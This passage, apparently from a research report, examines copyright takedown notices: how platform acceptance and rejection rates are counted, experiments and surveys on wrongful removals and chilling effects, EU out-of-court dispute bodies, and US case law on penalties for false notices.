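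Careless automation explains the episode better than weaponization does, because somebody trying to silence a critic or hurt a competitor would have reported pages that existed. The notices still took up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 838 notices take about 70 hours, which a large company can absorb but a volunteer-run forum probably can't.

The episode also distorted the statistics. Without Enforcity's notices, WordPress.com would have received 1,593 notices, and about 21% would have led to a removal. A year earlier, it had received 2,016 notices and 16% had led to a removal. One sender therefore accounts for all of the increase in volume and all of the fall in the removal rate, so the fall to 14% is not evidence that copyright owners in general had become less careful.

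None of this required AI, and older software produced far more notices. TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* (2021) reports that Automattic received 18,594 notices in 2020 and rejected 83% of them. Automattic (2021) counted about 7,000 from two firms in the second half of that year. AI has probably changed the cost of starting such an operation.

Most rejected notices do not look like attempts at abuse. In the second half of 2024, Automattic rejected 75% of copyright notices as incomplete and 8% as abusive. It classes notices as abusive if they target fair use or material that can't be copyrighted, or if they misrepresent who owns the work. It classes them as incomplete if they lack something the law requires or are duplicates, including repeat complaints about content it has already removed. A photographer who forgets to sign the form or reports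 the same stolen picture twice therefore adds to the rejection rate without saying anything untrue.

The removal rate has the opposite problem because it includes formally complete notices about sites that Automattic suspended for another reason, such as spam. The company says the rate would be "much lower" if it counted those notices as rejected. TorrentFreak reports that Automattic has removed content in response to 27% of the 123,211 notices received since it began counting in 2014. The lower rates of recent years could be due to worse notices, stricter reviewers or a different mix of senders, but the totals cannot show which.

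Trademark complaints to Automattic led to removal even less often, in 57 of 1,044 cases in the second half of 2024. The company says most of the trademark allegations it sees come from owners trying to suppress comment or criticism. No formal procedure would protect it from liability if it complied with these complaints, and it judges each one on whether the use infringes.

### Why acceptance rates differ so much

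Microsoft's search engine Bing, by contrast, accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses that copyright owners asked it to remove between January and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. The difference from WordPress.com is too large and has lasted too long for one bad sender to explain it. In 2020, WordPress.com's owner Automattic rejected 83% of notices, Reddit 27%, Google about 10% and Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's comparison. Reddit rejected 30% in the first half of 2026.

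An acceptance rate combines the accuracy of senders with the scrutiny of the operator. If v is the share of notices that are valid, s the chance that the operator accepts a valid one and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one, then

acceptance rate = vs + (1 − v)f

Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 notices, 700 of them valid. The first hardly checks them and accepts 99% of valid and invalid notices alike. The second accepts 90% of the valid notices and 10% of the invalid ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 66%. The second operator makes far fewer wrongful removals, but its published rate makes its senders look much less accurate than the first operator's, even though both groups were equally accurate.

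The same arithmetic shows that Bing's 0.29% rejection rate is weak evidence of how well it reviews reported addresses. If 10% of the addresses were invalid, Bing must have accepted at least 97% of the invalid ones, but if almost none were invalid, its reviewers may have done an excellent job. Microsoft also excludes requests that fail a preliminary check from the figure.

Automattic counted 838 notices from Enforcity and could act on none of them, while Enforcity says Google removed 95.6% of the addresses the firm reported to it. This comparison is rough, because the Google figure is Enforcity's own and Enforcity may have sent Google better notices. In the 2024 test on X, researchers reported the same kind of image through two forms, and only the copyright reports worked. That comparison is cleaner because the images were alike.

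A change in an operator's procedures can also greatly change its figures. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* shows that copyright reports about content the internet infrastructure company stores for its customers rose from 11,508 in the second half of 2024 to 124,872 in the first half of 2025. The share that led to action rose from 12% to 44%. Reports increased because Cloudflare had worked with rights holders to improve how it handled reports of pirated sports streams, and they then sent many more. A graph of the totals would not show this cause.

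Automated systems resolved 52,704 of the 54,357 reports to Cloudflare that led to action, typically in under an hour. The remaining 1,653 were not many more than the 1,394 reports that had led to action in the previous half-year. The higher acceptance rate probably reflects a new stream of reports about one kind of content, so it is not evidence that others who report to Cloudflare had become more accurate.

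### Open forms and restricted tools

YouTube publishes separate results for each of its copyright reporting tools, so readers can compare an open channel with restricted ones. Anyone can use the public webform, while the Copyright Match Tool and the Enterprise Webform are for narrower groups of rights holders. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged that 6.17% of the videos reported through the public webform had been reported abusively, meaning that the sender had probably made a false claim of ownership. The figure was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform.

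YouTube counts mistakes separately from abuse. Besides the abusive requests, 6.48% of webform requests were invalid for other reasons, such as a missing web address or a fan complaining for a creator without permission. On the Copyright Match Tool, mistakes were about four times as common as abuse. Restricting access to the tool seems to have kept out most abusers, but many people who misunderstand the law or the form still use it.

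TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that in 2025 YouTube again classed more than 6% of webform requests as probable false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices, equal to 9.9% of webform removals, so there must have been about 2.7 million removals. Six per cent of that is more than 160,000 videos, and YouTube must have caught more false claims than that, because it calculates the rate from all requests and not only from successful ones.

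These rates count only detected abuse, and YouTube may examine strangers' requests more closely than those from companies it has approved. That could explain some of the difference between the tools, but probably not all of it, because YouTube can withdraw access to a restricted tool from a sender who lies, whereas the same person can keep using the webform under another name.

Restricting access reduces deliberate lies but can make honest mistakes more damaging. Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, compares uploaded videos with files that approved rights holders supply. Only 4,454 rights holders used it in 2025, but they made 2.5 billion claims, more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site. One bad file can affect thousands of videos. In a case YouTube describes, a news channel supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against other channels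 that had used the footage, including NASA's.

### The same duplicate, counted four ways

Comparing platforms is harder still because they do not count the same things.

| Service and period | Unit | Share removed or acted on | What affects the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress.com, July–December 2025 | Notices | 14% | One firm sent 34% of the notices | TorrentFreak |
| Cloudflare hosting, January–June 2025 | Reports | 44% | Leaves out spam | Cloudflare |
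| Reddit, January–June 2026 | Posts, comments and other items | 55% | One notice can list many items | Van der Sar |
| YouTube webform, July–December 2023 | Videos | 86% | Includes videos that had already gone | YouTube |
| Bing, January–June 2026 | Web addresses | 99.71% | Leaves out requests that fail a first check | Microsoft |

A percentage of notices and a percentage of items can differ widely even within one company. Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* reports that Reddit rejected 30% of notices outright, yet 45% of the reported items stayed up or were gone for some other reason. If one sender submits a notice with 1,000 valid links and nine others each submit a notice with one bad link, 10% of the notices are valid but 99% of the links are.

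Platforms also count duplicate reports differently. When somebody reports content that is already gone, YouTube counts a removal, Automattic counts an incomplete notice and Cloudflare counts a report without action. Google left such requests out of the data it supplied for the 2013 sample. Victims of intimate-image abuse and their friends may well report the same picture several times, and the way duplicates are counted would then determine whether the published figures made them look reliable.

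An independent reviewer has to re-judge random samples of both accepted and rejected notices to separate the sender's accuracy from the operator's scrutiny. In the example with 700 valid notices, this review would find that the lax operator had accepted 297 invalid notices and rejected seven valid ones, while the careful operator had accepted 30 invalid notices and rejected 70 valid ones. This would show that the careful operator's problem was rejecting valid notices.

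### What objections leave out

Platforms often point to how few people object to removals. In the second half of 2024, Automattic received six counter-notices, all by the end of August, equal to 1.83% of the notices it had treated as valid. Cloudflare received four in early 2025, compared with more than 54,000 copyright reports that led to action. Uploaders of pirated sports streams may not object because they have no defence, but targets may also stay silent because they did not see the message, did not understand the procedure or were afraid to give their names to the person who had reported them.

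TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million YouTube Content ID claims in 2025, 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. About 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, therefore failed when disputed. That 0.35% would be the error rate only if everyone with a good case had objected. If one in ten did, the rate would be 3.5%, or about 87 million claims. EFF, a US digital rights group, criticised YouTube's first copyright report in 2021 for implying that the system protected creators adequately, when many of them have neither the time nor the money to press for improvements.

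The outcome of a dispute does not prove whether the claim was valid, because YouTube sends the dispute to the claimant, who can release the claim or reject the objection. If the claimant does nothing for 30 days, the uploader wins automatically, so some successful disputes must involve valid claims that the rights holder did not think worth defending. A lost dispute means only that the claimant disagreed. When uploaders appealed after losing in 2025, they won 75% of the time.

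Counter-notices can also be mistaken. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of those it received about removals in late 2023 and rejected 75.8%. Some lacked a legally required detail, such as an address, and others gave an explanation that is not a legal defence, such as having credited the copyright owner. Counter-notices followed 7.5% of webform removals. If YouTube forwarded these at the average rate, about 1.6% of webform removals led to a forwarded counter-notice. An operator that used this figure as its error rate would count a removal as correct whenever the user did not object or filled in the form badly.

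On Reddit, the number of valid counter-notices rose from 34 in the second half of 2025 to 221 in the first half of 2026, while the number of removed items grew by 19%. It seems more likely that users learned how to object, or that a few people filed many of the objections, than that removals became six times less accurate in six months without some visible cause. Even after the increase, Reddit restored 599 items, compared with nearly 259,000 removed.

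### Reports about phishing, threats and intimate images

Copyright figures may not carry over to other complaints, because much depends on whether a reviewer can see the problem. WP Engine's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2025) lists 448 notices of unlawful content that the web hosting company received in 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. The company acted on all 364 notices about phishing, which uses fake pages to trick people into giving up passwords or other private information, and on 23 of 27 about other fraud. It acted on only two of 31 copyright notices and none of 18 about trademarks. A reviewer can often recognise a fake login page by looking at it, but needs facts that are not on the page to check a claim of ownership.

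Cloudflare acted on only 31% of 131,405 phishing reports in the first half of 2025, or about 41,000. Its automated systems resolved 81,346 of the reports, so they must have closed at least 40,000 without action. Cloudflare says it commonly takes no action because a report is incomplete or invalid, or because it has already dealt with the content. If hundreds of people correctly report the same phishing page, the figures could therefore show one action and hundreds of reports that appear to have failed.

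Many of the complaints a host receives concern things it cannot judge from the content alone. Reports of illegal content rose on both WordPress.com and Tumblr in the first half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2025). WordPress.com received 88, up from 71 in the previous period. The largest groups concerned defamation (22) and intellectual property (16), which usually depend on facts the company cannot check.

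In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare received 49 reports of non-consensual intimate images, the category that matters most to victims of synthetic nudes. It acted on 15 of them, or 31%, the same rate as for phishing. For threats, it acted on six of 156 reports. The other 34 reports of intimate images may have been false, lacked a working link, or concerned pictures that were already gone. An operator that treated the 31% as a measure of honesty would conclude that about two-thirds of the people reporting intimate images were wrong, and might make its form stricter. But missing links would be a reason to make the form easier to fill in.

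## Experiments and surveys on removal and self-censorship

Some researchers have tested how readily hosts act on false notices by sending such notices themselves. In 2004, Nas built a website containing an 1871 work by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, and hosted it with ten Dutch providers. The site clearly stated that the work was in the public domain. Nas then demanded its removal in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven of the ten providers removed or blocked the site, sometimes without notifying its operator, according to Fiala and Husovec (2022) in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*.

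With only ten providers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In an even smaller test the same year, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung complained about a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires. These tests show that some hosts were gullible twenty years ago, but not how common such hosts are now.

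Fiala and Husovec cite field tests from 2011 and 2017 that also found providers complying with false notices. The closest recent repetition is the 2024 test on X, which accepted all 25 copyright reports. But those reports concerned sexual images, which a platform might want to remove anyway, so the test doesn't show how X would respond to a notice against a novel or a news story.

### A takedown system made of mazes

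Test complaints can reveal that a host removes lawful material, but not whether a different rule would have prevented the removal. To test this, Fiala and Husovec had 148 social science students at Tilburg University play a takedown game in pairs. One student acted as the platform and the other as the creator, although the instructions called them only A and B and never mentioned copyright.

In each round, the platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and it removed the content if it answered "yes." Half the mazes had a solution, so half the content deserved removal. The creator could study the same maze for 30 seconds, since real creators know their own work better than a platform does.

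Both players started each round with 10 tokens. When the platform removed something, the creator lost 4 tokens, whether or not the removal was correct, and the platform lost nothing. Wrongly keeping something carried a delayed risk for the platform. Each such mistake in a set of five rounds added ten percentage points to its chance of losing everything it had earned in that set.

The creator could pay two tokens to object. The computer discarded three out of four objections, to imitate how little attention real platforms give them. When an objection got through, the platform lost one token and could change its answer.

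Under these rules, the creator earns more on average by staying silent. A creator who accepts a removal keeps 6 tokens. One who objects ends up with 8 if the platform restores the content and 4 if nothing happens. Even if the platform always restored content when asked, objecting would leave the creator with an average of only 5.

Everyone played 15 rounds like this, swapping roles after every five. About half the groups then played another 15 rounds under the same rules, while the rest could also use an outside dispute body like the one Fiala and Husovec had proposed. A creator whose objection had failed could pay this body 5 tokens for a ruling, which was always correct. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens, so a creator who overturned a wrongful removal finished the round with 11. A creator who lost finished with minus 1. If the platform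 never backs down, creators earn more on average by going to the body than by staying silent only when they are at least 58% sure they are right.

| Last 15 rounds | Without the dispute body | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful content removed at first (share of all decisions) | 30% | 19% |
| Unlawful content kept at first (share of all decisions) | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
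| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Without the body, the students learned to behave as real platforms and creators seem to. Between the first 15 rounds and the last 15, the share of platforms' decisions that were wrong rose from 28% to 42%, and the share of those errors that were wrongful removals rose from 59% to 72%. The platforms became less accurate despite their practice at solving mazes, presumably because they had noticed that "yes" was the safe answer. Creators contested 20% of removals at first and 12% later. They had good reason to give up, since platforms changed their answer after only one of the seven objections that got through in the later rounds.

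Correct outcomes were 17 percentage points more common with the body in place, mostly because of its rulings. The platforms' first answers were wrong 37% of the time with the body and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Reconsidering after objections lowered the error rate to 36%, and the body's rulings then lowered it to 25%. Creators took 90 of the 97 eligible cases to the body and won 58. The prospect of a ruling made platforms more accurate on easy mazes, where 74% of first answers were correct instead of 61%, but made no difference on hard ones.

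The body looks less impressive when compared with the earlier rounds. The groups that gained access to it had already been reaching correct outcomes 70% of the time, and their rise to 75% was not statistically significant. Most of the gap opened because the other groups got worse, so the body seems to have prevented a decline in accuracy more than it improved accuracy.

It also did little about unlawful content that stayed up. Creators almost never contested decisions to keep their content, so most of the mistakes left at the end were of this kind. Such a mistake may be tolerable for a copied song, but for an intimate image it is more harmful than a wrongful removal, and the game had no player representing the person pictured.

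No one in the game sent notices, so it provides evidence about over-removal and silent targets, but not about how false senders would react to a dispute body. The payoffs also made over-removal profitable from the start, so the experiment shows that people discover and follow that incentive, but not that every real platform has it. A search engine, for example, loses quality when it drops good results, and Google has fought many requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten".

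Several other simplifications favour the dispute body. A maze has a definite answer, while experts may disagree about whether a video is a parody. Restored content regained its full value in the game, but a restored news story would not. The game also tested only one reason for silence, the expectation that the platform will not listen. Fiala and Husovec note that real creators may also fear that the platform will retaliate by quietly hiding their posts.

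### Europe's dispute bodies

The EU has since created something similar through Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, which lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified out-of-court body. There were nine of these bodies in eight countries when Eder, Russo and colleagues wrote *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success.

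The real system differs from the laboratory version in important ways. Users generally pay nothing and platforms cover the costs, so users have no financial reason to bring only strong cases. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, people whose notices of illegal content were rejected can also use the system, so it can address both wrongful removals and wrongful refusals to remove content. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but the rulings do not bind them.

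One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made 10,285 decisions and found for the user in 88% of them. That figure is misleading because in 72% of all decisions the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. In the 2,907 cases where staff examined the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Similarly, User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review.

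Even the 59% figure does not measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people choose which decisions to dispute. More than a third of the cases that the centre's staff examined came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or ethnic hatred, and these groups won 68% of their cases. But when users objected that a platform had left up misinformation, the centre sided with the platform 69% of the time.

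The centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it examined and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. It examined over three times as many decisions to leave content up as removals, partly because its staff can follow a link to content that is still online. They depend on the platform to supply removed content, and in about two-thirds of removal cases the platform did not, so the arrangement works worst for the targets of false reports.

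It works even worse for people who have lost an account. They sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it received the content it needed in fewer than 150. Meta supplied that content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube had supplied nothing by August 2025, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. YouTube has since begun to share some content.

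Platforms' compliance varies just as much. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok acted in line with User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases. The three campaign groups had received more than 1,000 decisions from Appeals Centre Europe, which knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

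TikTok has also ignored some rulings. In one case, somebody had used AI to make a newsreader appear to speak a false voiceover about the war in Ukraine. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April 2026.

In the laboratory, most of the benefit came from the rulings themselves, because they took effect automatically. When platforms ignore rulings, that benefit disappears, and only the costs remain as a reason for platforms to decide more carefully in the first place. The laboratory results suggest that costs have this effect only in easy cases. The centre also took an average of 65 days to decide, by which time most posts have lost their audience. It doesn't accept disputes about copyright or impersonation, so its record provides little evidence about the takedown route that abusers are known to use most.

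Platforms' own appeal systems handle far more disputes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through these systems by February 2026, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The figures don't show what share of all decisions users contest, but they suggest that indifference alone doesn't explain why copyright counter-notices are rare. An internal appeal usually takes a few taps and doesn't send the user's home address to the accuser.

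### Posting less after a notice

A false notice can remove one item and also suppress future posts if it makes its target more cautious. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech for fear of the consequences.

In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that received copyright notices in January or February 2020. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of behaviour before and after an event. On average, accounts tweeted less after the notice, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to decline.

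Both changes were significant at p < 0.001, but with more than 500 tweets per account, even a slight change can be significant at that level. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) gives a rough comparison from accounts whose posts Twitter withheld in particular countries. These accounts typically posted only modestly less afterwards. Their engagement and follower growth fell much more sharply when the censoring government was that of their main audience. A sender who wants to silence somebody may therefore gain more from the target's lost reach than from any fear the notice creates.

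Fear is also only one possible explanation for what Matias and colleagues found. People are more likely to receive a notice as they post more, so a sample of accounts that received notices will include many at an unusually busy time. Many of them would have slowed down anyway, which would produce a rise in posting followed by a decline. Suspensions could also explain the decline, because suspended accounts will look like people who chose to stop posting unless researchers exclude them.

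A third possibility is that some users had been sharing pirated films and stopped, which would be a real but desirable effect of the notice. Counting tweets cannot distinguish this from a critic who stops quoting the company she writes about.

A comparison with similar accounts that received no notice would rule out the first explanation and help assess others. Matias and colleagues called their 2020 version preliminary and planned a follow-up with a matched comparison group. The 2023 version reports the same number of accounts and tweets and uses the same before-and-after method. The evidence supports the conclusion that posting fell after notices, but it does not yet show that the notices caused all of the decline.

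### What Penney found on the blogs themselves

For *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, an Oxford thesis, Penney visited 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts named in copyright notices. The reported content was offline on 88% of the blogs and 97% of the Twitter accounts. Google had suspended 32% of the blogs, and Twitter had suspended 29% of the accounts. Users had deleted or moved 13% of the blogs and deleted or locked 11% of the accounts.

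Missing content is too broad a measure of chilling. Penney uses it because users could have filed a counter-notice to get their content back, but somebody who leaves a pirated album offline has not given up any lawful speech, and a suspension is the platform's choice. People also abandon blogs for many reasons, and without a comparison group of blogs that received no notice, nobody can say how many of the 13% would have disappeared anyway.

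Penney's assessment of fair use allows a narrower count. Among blogs that were still running but had lost the reported item, 11% had a likely fair use or related defence and another 17% had a possible one. For Twitter, the figures were 15% and 23%. As a share of everyone who received a notice, about 5% of bloggers and 8% of Twitter users kept their accounts but left material offline that they probably had a right to post. Including the possible defences raises these estimates to about 12% and 21%. The estimates don't show why people left the material offline. Some may have decided that restoring an old tweet wasn't worth filling in a legal form.

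Some users with a good defence may have contested the removals or simply reposted. Among the few items still online, at least 40% of the blog posts had a likely defence, and the breakdown for Twitter implies that all 17 tweets did. Blogger made reposting easier by turning a reported post into a draft that its author could edit and publish again, which may be why 12% of the blog posts were back online but only 3.4% of the tweets.

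Penney's published article, *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), combines the analysis of blogs and tweets with a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 people. Penney explained in an interview with Lumen that the survey used hypothetical situations similar to receiving a copyright notice. The answers suggested that a notice would discourage a range of online activities and would affect women more than men. Legal information could reduce the effect.

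People say they would do less after a personal legal threat, and those who receive one do post less. Stated intentions and observed behaviour have different weaknesses as evidence, so their agreement makes a chilling effect more credible than either would alone. But they agree on little else. Tweet counts don't show why people post less, and people are poor judges of how long they will stay frightened. The findings that threats affect women more and that legal information helps rest on what people said they would do. The benefit of legal information is worth testing in the field, because a platform could add a plain explanation of fair use to its removal messages at almost no cost.

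Citron and Penney surveyed nearly 1,300 US adults about a law against cyberharassment and found that it would have a negligible chilling effect on speech, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*. The centre argues that harassment itself silences its victims. If so, a reporting channel that removes abuse could increase speech overall, and an operator that counted only the people silenced by reporting would overstate the harm that reporting does.

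Interview and laboratory findings agree more closely on why targets do not object. Fiesler and Zacher (2021) found that some creators who understood the counter-notice process still considered it hopeless, according to the research wiki Copyright Evidence. These creators cited the resources needed and the power imbalance, and some saw no point in arguing with an automated decision. Having to disclose a real name was another obstacle. The students in the maze game faced no lawyers and revealed no names, yet they too objected less as they learned that objections rarely worked. Futility alone can therefore deter people from objecting, and a platform could reduce it by reading objections and reversing its mistakes.

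*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of journalists and security researchers in which half of respondents had received at least one legal threat over their work. People who have been threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the share among all journalists and security researchers could be lower.

### What people who flag fear and want

People who send reports can also lose confidence in a channel. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups. They valued flagging because it was anonymous, but a few still worried about retaliation. One had spoken out against a post and then flagged it, and the account's owner later sent her private insults. Another feared that someone with bad intentions could become a moderator and see who had flagged what.

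When the researchers asked whether flags should be visible to other users, several participants said yes because they thought a post with many flags was more likely to be removed. Others said they would show their flags only to close friends. Visible flags would also help people organise a pile-on and let abusers see who had complained about them.

Participants complained more often about being ignored than about retaliation. One did not flag a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Participants wanted something like parcel tracking for their reports, with a confirmation, updates on the review and a final decision.

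In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) ran an experiment with 2,936 US adults to see whether a better form would help. Each participant chose one of seven posts that broke common platform rules, such as a claim that drinking bleach prevents COVID-19, and reported it through one of 54 randomly assigned versions of a flagging form. The versions differed in how finely they categorized violations, how much of the rules they showed, whether they had a text box, and whether they described the reviewer as human, automated or not at all. Participants then rated the process on a seven-point scale.

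Showing the rules made the process seem more transparent, and a text box made people feel more able to express their objection. Both are easy to add, but participants rated their impressions of a form, not their trust in a platform after it had made a decision. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed lost faith at that later stage, when they heard nothing or found the post still up. A good form may even raise expectations that the review does not meet.

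The experiment also cannot show whether either change would reduce false flags, because every post in it broke the rules. A text box might help a reviewer spot a baseless complaint, unless a language model wrote the text. In their written suggestions, Shim and Jhaver's participants asked platforms to stop people from using flags to take down acceptable posts, and wanted to know whether reviewers were politically neutral.

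Zhang and colleagues' interviewees knew about such abuse too, though none admitted to it. Most thought platforms should prioritise certain users' flags. Some favoured users with a good reporting history, and others celebrities, whose large audiences they took as a sign of trustworthiness.

Several people had flagged posts because friends asked them to, and one said of such requests, "I might flag the post without even checking it". He trusted his friend and meant no harm. But an operator that counts flags would treat his flag as an independent judgment, and someone with a grudge and enough loyal friends could get them to mass-report a post that none of them had read.

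## Penalties for false claims in law and in court

US copyright law treats lying very differently from carelessness, such as flagging a post as a favour to a friend without reading it. Under Section 512(f) of the DMCA, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes copyright, or in a counter-notice that a host removed something by mistake, must pay the resulting damages, costs and legal fees. A Senate committee wrote in 1998 that it was "acutely concerned" to protect users against removals without proper justification (EFF, 2020).

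### What "knowingly" came to mean

The first major ruling favoured the targets. Students had published leaked emails about problems with Diebold's voting machines, and Diebold sent copyright notices to the internet providers that carried the emails. In 2004, a federal court in California held Diebold liable, reasoning that a sender acts knowingly if reasonable care would have revealed the truth. Diebold had never sued anyone for infringement, which the court took as a strong sign that it only wanted to suppress embarrassing material. The company settled for $125,000.

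Two months later, in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set a much more lenient standard. Michael Rossi ran a website that advertised full-length films but, he said, offered none. The association, which represents film studios, complained to his internet provider without trying to download a film. The judges held that a sender needs only an honest belief, and escapes liability for a mistake "even if the copyright owner acted unreasonably in making the mistake". They argued that Congress could easily have required a reasonable belief but chose not to.

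A dispute over a home video then tested how much thought an honest belief requires. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted 29 seconds of her children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, recognised the song and added the video to a list of more than 200 that Universal asked YouTube to remove. His guidelines required him to check whether the song was the focus of a video but did not mention fair use. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because it lacked the required statement about perjury. She then found free legal help and sent another, and YouTube restored the video about six weeks after removing it.

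In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016, amending a 2015 ruling), the Ninth Circuit held that senders must consider fair use before they file a takedown notice. But if a sender honestly decides that a use is not fair, a court is "in no position to dispute" that belief, even if it would have decided otherwise. The judges left it to a jury to decide whether Universal had considered fair use well enough, and the case later settled.

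An August 2026 ruling shows how little consideration of fair use can be enough to protect the sender of a copyright takedown notice from liability. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, had posted clips of city meetings recorded by the local public access station. A station employee read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and concluded that clips without editing or commentary did not qualify. The station sent notices covering 15 videos, and YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the court held that no reasonable jury could find that the station lacked an honest belief in its claims, and it considered any wish to censor the channel irrelevant.

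EFF, which represented Channel 781 and plans to appeal, argues that this standard reduces the duty to consider fair use to a formality. The main argument for the standard is that even lawyers disagree about fair use. If the law punished unreasonable beliefs, a photographer who misjudged a parody might have to pay the other side's legal fees, and many photographers would stop sending notices. But under the lenient standard, the target bears all the harm from her mistake, as in Huang's example of the two copyright owners.

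### Lies about who owns the work

The sender of the notice against Press Gazette claimed to own text that it had not written, and courts disagree about whether Section 512(f) covers such a lie. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, describes a ruling that the section covers only false claims of infringement, not false claims of authorship or ownership. By contrast, a Michigan court had found a violation in 2024 because the senders owned no copyright in anything they had reported.

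Lying about ownership can also be perjury, because the sender swears in the notice to be the owner or to act for the owner. Goldman says, however, that nobody has ever been prosecuted for this. Somebody who steals or invents an owner's identity could therefore avoid both penalties, although this is one of the most deliberate forms of abuse.

### What targets win when they sue

The best count of outcomes is Goldman's *How Have Section 512(f) Cases Fared Since 2017?*, which covers every ruling he and a research assistant could find from January 2017 to early 2019. At least 25 cases mentioned Section 512(f), but more than half of the opinions did not analyse it, and no one suing under it won on the merits. Goldman could think of only two final rulings in favour of people suing under it in the law's first 21 years, one of them in the Diebold case.

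The other was a 2015 judgment for Automattic and Oliver Hotham, a student journalist whose blog it hosted. Hotham had published a statement from a group called Straight Pride UK, whose press officer, Nick Steiner, then claimed copyright in it. Steiner did not defend the case, and the court awarded about $25,000. Goldman does not know whether Automattic collected any of it. The law firm Finnegan notes that the award covered legal costs and the time spent dealing with the notice, but not damage to reputation, emotional distress or chilled speech. Those may be the worst effects of a false notice for a critic.

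This count leaves out settlements and doesn't measure how many people chose not to lie for fear of a lawsuit. Still, Goldman found it hard to believe that copyright owners had failed to check their claims only twice in 21 years. YouTube's figures support his doubt, since they imply that senders probably made false ownership claims against more than 160,000 videos in 2025 alone.

A few more plaintiffs have won since then. Goldman, in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, reports that a seller of car stickers beat a rival, a result an appeals court later upheld. The game company Bungie won a ruling against a man who posed as its employee and sent YouTube 96 false notices in retaliation for the removal of his own video (Goldman 2024, *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*). Bungie had money, lawyers and clear evidence of impersonation, while most targets of false notices have none of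 these.

Even an undefended case can bring in little money. A record label sued a singer who had contributed three seconds of vocals to a song and then claimed to own all of it. She did not respond, and in January 2026 a magistrate judge recommended an award of about $19,000, a sixth of what the label had asked for. Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* breaks the award into $14,600 in legal fees, $4,100 in other costs and $360.63 in lost streaming income. A sensible target would not spend $14,600 to recover $360 unless confident of getting the fees back. In another case, the party that sued had to pay the other side $91,000.

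The hardest thing to prove is what the sender of a false notice was thinking, and the sender holds most of the direct evidence. After a full trial in *Shaffer v. Kavarnos* (2025), the judge concluded that the evidence "falls just short" of showing that the sender had failed to consider fair use. Without direct evidence, the judge wrote, a target would probably have to "stack inference upon inference" (Goldman, in *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”*).

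Section 512(f) can also limit a target's remedies. In September 2026, a Texas court held that it allows only damages, so a target cannot use it to get a court order against further notices. The same month, an Oregon court let an artist's Section 512(f) claim proceed but dismissed her state-law claim for interference with her business, holding that federal law preempted it.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, is a cheaper route. The board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* explains that awards cover only losses the target can prove, and that the board hears claims only against people living in the United States. The residency requirement limits the board's use against an invented company or a contractor overseas.

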